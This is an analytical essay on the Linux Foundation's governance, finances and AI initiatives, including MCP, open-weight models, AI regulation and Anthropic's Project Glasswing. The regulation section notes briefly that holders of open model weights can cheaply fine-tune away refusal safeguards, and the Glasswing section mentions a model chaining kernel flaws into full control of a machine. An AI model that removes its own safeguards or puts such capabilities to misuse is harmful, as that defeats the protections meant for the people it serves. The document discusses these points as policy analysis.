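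Individual supporters could elect two at-large directors until January 2016, when the foundation changed its bylaws to end those elections. Critics objected that it had removed the only seats companies did not control. Zemlin replied that the directors and the ratio of corporate to community directors had stayed the same, and that only the way the foundation recruited community directors had changed.

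He was right that the seats survived. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Foundation Announces a New Board of Directors* reported that Erica Brescia and Ruff replaced Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee as at-large directors. According to the tax filings, this happened in 2016. Brescia was a founder of the software company Bitnami, and Ruff ran the open source office at the disk maker Western Digital.

But the reply did not address the objection, which was about who chose the directors. According to the 2024 filing, each platinum member may appoint one director, up to a total of 20, while gold members elect up to three and silver members elect one. The filing lists no individual members and gives individuals no vote. Brescia still had an at-large seat at the end of 2025, almost ten years after she joined.

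The share of at-large directors has also fallen since the first board, when they held three of 15 seats. The 2025 report labels three of 23 directors as at large, and Ruff, whom it lists as chair without a company, could be counted as a fourth. A board like this can be neutral among the foundation's corporate members, but individual developers depend on those members to choose people who will represent them.

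### The kernel's share of the money

The foundation's 2025 budget set aside $8.4 million for the Linux kernel, about 3% of spending. Critics see this as a small share for the project the foundation is named after, especially since Zemlin defended keeping the name because of its reputation.

The percentage is a poor measure of neglect. It has fallen largely because other projects brought in their own money. If members of the CNCF pay for work on Kubernetes, the Linux Foundation cannot simply spend their dues on the kernel. The $8.4 million is also more than the foundation's revenue in 2007, without adjusting for inflation, and the kernel's share of spending is slightly larger than its share of the project communities.

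More broadly, Zemlin argues that the foundation's budget leaves out most of the work. In a newsletter that Wladawsky-Berger describes, Zemlin complained that people did not understand the role of member companies, which employ most, if not all, of the key maintainers of the foundation's largest projects. Kernel figures support his point. Linux 6.16 had 2,057 contributors, and $8.4 million divided among them would come to about $4,100 each, far too little to pay for their time.

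That answer works best for parts of the kernel that companies need for their products, and less well for shared maintenance that nobody in particular is responsible for, which was the problem with OpenSSL. The budget does not show how much of the $8.4 million goes to such work.

### Executive pay

The Information reported that median pay for the foundation's top executives was roughly $705,000 in 2022, 52% more than four years earlier. The median at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was about $376,000, although its revenue was only slightly lower. Critics told The Information that the Linux Foundation was losing touch with the egalitarian roots of open source.

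Zemlin's total pay, including benefits and deferred pay, has risen much more slowly than revenue:

| Year | Revenue | Zemlin's total pay | Pay as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $9.6 million | $362,904 | 3.8% |
| 2015 | $39.3 million | $645,017 | 1.6% |
| 2019 | $124.5 million | $1,151,332 | 0.9% |
| 2022 | $177.1 million | $1,112,749 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $220.7 million | $1,403,184 | 0.6% |

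His base salary in 2024 was $400,000, so most of the total came from other forms of pay. Torvalds received more, $1,613,976.

According to the foundation's 2024 filing, a board committee approves the executive director's pay based on performance and market salaries for comparable jobs. The choice of comparable jobs matters a great deal. Other business leagues are a closer match than Wikimedia, because the Linux Foundation is legally a business league and gets much of its money from companies, while Wikimedia is a charity that relies on public donations. Civic Intelligence ranks the foundation's highest pay, Torvalds's, above that of 75% of business leagues of similar size. Zemlin's would rank somewhat lower, which makes him well paid for the head of a trade association, but not exceptionally so.

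## AI projects and Zemlin's case for open AI

The Linux Foundation hosts much of the software that companies use to build and run AI models, but none of the leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models private. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, but each company still develops its own. Three bodies do most of the foundation's AI work, which covers software frameworks, data tools and protocols.

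### Frameworks and data tools

LF AI & Data, the oldest, began in March 2018 as the LF Deep Learning Foundation, with a model-sharing system contributed by AT&T and Tech Mahindra. It took its present name in 2020 after merging with a group that worked on data software. Its projects include ONNX, a file format from Microsoft and Facebook for moving models between frameworks, and Milvus, a database from the start-up Zilliz that finds items with similar meanings. A governing board and a technical council divide the work, as is usual at the Linux Foundation.

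The PyTorch Foundation began in September 2022, when Meta gave the Linux Foundation PyTorch, which developers use to define and train neural networks. AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia took the first seats on the governing board, while maintainers, who serve as individuals, decide what goes into the code. In 2025 the PyTorch Foundation also took in vLLM, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that runs trained models efficiently; DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for training large models; and Ray, which spreads work over many computers.

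Zemlin regards PyTorch as proof that neutral governance works. In the slides for his May keynote in Minneapolis, *Sometimes you eat the bear. Sometimes the bear eats you* (2026), he listed chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei and others that can run it, and wrote that neutral governance was "exactly why". This overstates the effect of neutrality. Google's and AMD's chips could already run PyTorch while Meta controlled it, because chip makers support whatever their customers use. Neutral ownership does make it safer for chip makers to keep investing, since Meta can no longer control the project alone.

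### The Agentic AI Foundation

In September 2025 Zemlin expected a collective effort on AI agents to take some time. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in several steps, using other software. The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December that year. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes it as a "directed fund", meaning it has its own members and budget but remains part of the Linux Foundation.

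The Agentic AI Foundation could start quickly because its donors brought projects developers were already using. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools and data. The payments company Block contributed goose, a program for building and running agents on a user's own computer. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard text file with instructions for coding agents working on a particular project. In its launch announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) said that more than 60,000 open source projects and agent frameworks had adopted AGENTS.md since August.

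Suppose a company wants AI assistants to be able to use its calendar. It writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists the available actions, such as "move a meeting", and the information each one needs. An assistant connects to the server and gives the list to its model. When a user asks to move a meeting, the model writes a request with the meeting's name and the new time. The assistant sends the request to the server, which changes the calendar and returns the result for the model to read.

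Without a common protocol, ten assistants and 100 tools could need 1,000 separate connections. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each assistant and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations. The Linux Standard Base (LSB) offered software vendors a similar reduction in work.

As with Kubernetes, rivals had reason to want a neutral organization to control the protocol. If Anthropic owned MCP, it could change it to suit its own model, Claude, and OpenAI would have to adopt the changes or break its customers' connections. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said the donation would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven".

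Fear of Anthropic's control had not stopped its rivals from using MCP. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it before the donation, and developers had published more than 10,000 servers. The new foundation therefore gave companies a reason to keep using a standard that was already dominant, whereas the Free Standards Group had tried to create one with the LSB.

The eight platinum members at the launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another 41 companies joined at lower levels. Early in 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation added 97 members and named David Nalley as chair of its governing board. It also has a separate technical committee, as the CNCF does.

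By May, Zemlin counted more than 184 members, seven working groups on subjects such as security and agents' identities, and 120 million MCP installations a month. The installation count is a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. He wants the Agentic AI Foundation to do for agents what the CNCF did for cloud computing. But the foundation still hosted only its three original projects, and his diagram of the software a working agent needs included several products it did not host.

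He also wrote that the open layer had arrived before the closed one in agentic AI. That is true of some protocols, but MCP began as an internal Anthropic project, and many of the agents that use it, including ChatGPT and Claude, are proprietary.

### What open models are worth

Zemlin often starts his case for open AI with the value of open source in general. According to InfoQ's *Zemlin at Open Source Summit EU*, he told the August 2025 conference that companies took about $9 trillion of value for granted. The number comes from research by Frank Nagle, who has since become the Linux Foundation's chief economist. It is an estimate of what companies would have to spend to replace the open source software they use. Most of that software has nothing to do with AI, so the estimate is weak evidence of the value of open models.

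In his 2026 slides, Zemlin wrote that open models are about six times cheaper than closed ones, deliver about 90% of the performance and account for 30% of global use, up from 1% in 2024. He cited an estimate from Nagle's work that businesses are missing out on $24.8 billion a year by not using open models more.

That last number depends on how much the missing 10% matters. A company that uses a model to sort customer emails may not notice the difference, but one that uses an agent to write complicated software may pay far more for a model that fails less often. Some companies probably overpay out of habit. But when so many still choose the expensive option, that is also evidence that cheaper models do not always meet their needs.

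Zemlin credits open source software with much of the fall in the cost of running AI models. Programs such as vLLM let the same chips serve more users. But closed companies benefit as well, and Zemlin lists OpenAI as a user of Ray in his slides. Open software that lowers running costs can therefore help closed models compete on price.

Zemlin's best example in his case for open AI was R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and the shares of several American technology companies fell sharply. In *DeepSeek Proves It*, Zemlin (2025) wrote that R1 rivalled leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. He cited a fiftyfold reduction in the cost of reasoning, "if DeepSeek's postings are accurate".

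Zemlin was most interested in how the work spread. DeepSeek used R1 to produce worked examples and trained smaller models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on those examples, a technique called distillation. It then released the improved models for others to use. Critics had accused DeepSeek of free riding on Meta and Alibaba, but Zemlin replied that building on earlier work was the whole point of open source.

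He also argued that cheaper models would not reduce spending on computers, because lower prices would lead people to use AI for more things. He seems to have been right. His 2026 slides put capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at $700 billion that year, up 60% from the year before.

His claims about how quickly open models catch up with closed ones have been less reliable. A day after the DeepSeek post, Zemlin (2025) wrote in *We Have No Moat* that the lead of closed models had shrunk to 24 hours. His evidence was that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had published an open version of OpenAI's Deep Research a day after the original. But Hugging Face had copied the software that lets a model search the web and organize its findings, which is much easier than training an equally good model. In 2026 he put the gap at three to six months, which is more realistic,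 although he also described it as "measured in weeks" on the same slide.

At the August 2025 conference, Zemlin said OpenAI's release of gpt-oss that month validated DeepSeek's approach. InfoQ called gpt-oss OpenAI's first open source model, but OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and it did not publish gpt-oss's training data. The release showed that even OpenAI saw an advantage in offering an open-weight model, but not that it expected such models to replace its best ones, which it still kept private.

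Zemlin expects open models to become ordinary infrastructure and most of the profit to go to companies that build useful products on them. He points to Linux, open source databases and Kubernetes, which all grew alongside closed rivals. "Open wins in technologies that drive a shared benefit. Always," he wrote in February 2025. But Windows remained dominant on desktops, where Zemlin had expected in 2007 that Linux would be competing with Microsoft within five years.

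Thousands of developers can each improve a small part of Linux, but they cannot add their work to a large model's parameters in the same way. Someone has to pay for a long training run, and a company that publishes one model for free may keep the next one private. Distillation makes it cheaper to catch up, but the new model still has to be trained on a strong model's outputs.

### Open weights, open data and the members' interests

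Open-weight models also disclose less than open source software. A programmer can read source code to learn what a program will do and how to change it, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, and they do not reveal what data the developer used. People can test the model, run it privately and train it further, but they usually cannot rebuild it. Zemlin acknowledged that Hugging Face was trying to recreate the training code and data that DeepSeek had left out of R1.

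By 2026 he had made this problem part of his argument. "Open weights without open data is half a movement," he wrote in his slides, which mark models as open and data as closed. He proposed an international consortium to buy or pool training data and estimated that licensing the major publishers' entire output would cost $1 billion to $3 billion. His model for the consortium was the Overture Maps Foundation, through which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom combine map data.

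Map data is easier to share than publishers' work because the companies in Overture mainly want to use the data, while publishers want to sell theirs. A single licence for everyone could end the separate deals publishers now make with AI companies. Zemlin calls the obstacle "a money problem", but publishers would also have to agree to let anyone reuse their work.

Another objection is that many Linux Foundation members profit when models are free. Cloud companies rent out the computers that run them, Nvidia sells the chips, and software companies would rather build on a free model than pay a competitor. Meta, which gave away its Llama models, has also worked with the foundation on its study of the economic effects of open source AI. Zemlin called his view "biased" in the DeepSeek post, and argued that open source would be good for everyone, including China, the United States and the large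 technology companies.

The members' interests are a reason to look for outside evidence, though they do not make his figures wrong. Those interests also differ, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for the Agentic AI Foundation while selling closed models.

### Regulation and models that cannot be recalled

Zemlin made his strongest statement on government control in the DeepSeek post, where he wrote that open technology in the hands of the community "is like rain. You can't pause or stop ..." He was replying to people who saw AI as an arms race between the United States and China, and he did not name a law or bill. He had been just as general in a December 2023 keynote, when he said that generative AI "was built on open technology", as reported in SiliconANGLE's *As enterprises adopt AI, open-source leaders worry about regulatory and proprietary issues* (2023).

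He was more specific in 2026, when he listed the training-data disclosure rules in the European Union's AI Act among the "legal clouds" that make data harder to use. The rules require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. His complaint is odd because he wants data to be more open. He may mean that disclosure helps copyright owners decide whom to sue, which could make companies more cautious about the data they use.

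His comparison with rain also supports the main safety argument against releasing powerful models. A company can withdraw a closed model or block a customer who misuses it. Once people have downloaded an open model's parameters, the company cannot get them back. If nobody can stop a technology after its release, developers have more reason to test it carefully beforehand.

California legislators faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. Under the bill, if a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to assess its risks and be able to shut it down. A California State Assembly document explained that the shutdown rule covered only models that developers controlled, so a downloaded model would not contain a "kill switch". That addressed one complaint from open source developers, but it left no way to shut down downloaded copies.

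Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that the bill could still discourage companies from releasing large models. If the models threatened human survival, as some of the bill's supporters believed, nobody should offer them for free download. Otherwise, the bill would make useful tools scarcer for little benefit.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the parameters can train the model a little more so that it stops refusing. According to Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, the bill would have given people who modified an open model duties of their own only if they spent at least $10 million on the changes, and removing refusals usually costs far less.

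Zemlin accepts part of this objection. His slides list open-weight models among the tools that attackers use. He answers that defenders can have the same or better AI, can see into their own systems and would have 100 times as many people if they worked together. That is a reasonable reply in computer security, where a defender can find a flaw first and fix it. These advantages would not help much against someone who used a model to make a biological weapon, because people's vulnerability to a disease can't be fixed the way a software flaw can.

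### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Zemlin applied this approach to defence using a model that was not open. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the Linux Foundation and ten other partners would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model was better at this than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access to more than 40 other organizations but did not plan a general release, because attackers could use the same abilities.

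Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Zemlin's slides wrongly describe this as remote code execution, which would let the attacker run programs on the machine. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD and Linux flaws by the time of the announcement.

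Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $2.5 million, through the Linux Foundation, to two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation. In March those programmes had received grants totalling $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). The grants were meant to help maintainers deal with a flood of security reports, many from automated tools.

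In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) wrote that the best security tools should not belong only to organizations "with the cash and the headcount". Maintainers would get free access to an AI model that could find problems and suggest fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer who had been sceptical, told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good".

Finding flaws was faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open source projects and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched, or about 6%, according to its own count, quoted in a post on the security site Openwall (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details.

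The low number is less strange than Schneier suggested, because Anthropic was following the usual practice of giving maintainers up to 90 days before publishing a flaw, and the project was only 45 days old on 22 May. Publishing details earlier would have helped attackers, but secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the flaws were. The count shows how much work the model had created for maintainers.

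Glasswing is hard to reconcile with Zemlin's claim that nobody can hold back AI. Anthropic was holding back a model, and he welcomed the project without asking the company to release the model's parameters. He took wide access to mean free use by trusted maintainers, which is much narrower than what he means by open source. Anthropic could still change the terms or end the access.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the restriction only gives defenders a head start. Zemlin called this "the most dangerous period" and expects open models to catch up within months, so defenders would have to fix as much as they could before then. Anthropic also expected the abilities to spread soon. It added about 150 organizations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it moved the existing members into a broader programme with three levels of access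 for security professionals.

### AI-written contributions

Maintainers also have to review a growing amount of ordinary code written with AI. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation's research group published a survey on the subject, sponsored by Red Hat. The foundation had invited open source contributors and maintainers to take part, whether or not they used generative AI.

The main results are in the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*:

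| Maintainers' answers | All projects | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Report a growing number of contributions | 59% | 69% |
| Estimated share of proposed changes that are low-quality "AI slop" | 25% | 31% |

The press release's headline said AI cut coding time in half, but its summary said AI raised productivity by "up to 50%", which is a smaller gain. A developer who is 50% more productive still needs two-thirds of the time to finish the same task, and "up to" means 50% is the maximum. The share of slop is also an estimate by maintainers, who may remember the worst submissions most clearly.

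In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter, the foundation's head of research, reported that 71% of maintainers thought AI made it easier for people to contribute. But in projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% said AI-assisted work had made reviews take longer, and burnout had overtaken code quality as their main concern. Some submissions looked clean but lacked proper tests or did not fit the rest of the program.

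Zemlin told the August 2025 conference that AI-written code needed security checks and supervision by maintainers. By May 2026 he was warning that AI-generated reports were overwhelming maintainers. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had ended its rewards for reporting security flaws in January because checking false reports took too much time. Zemlin asked companies that depend on an important project to give it money, staff or both.
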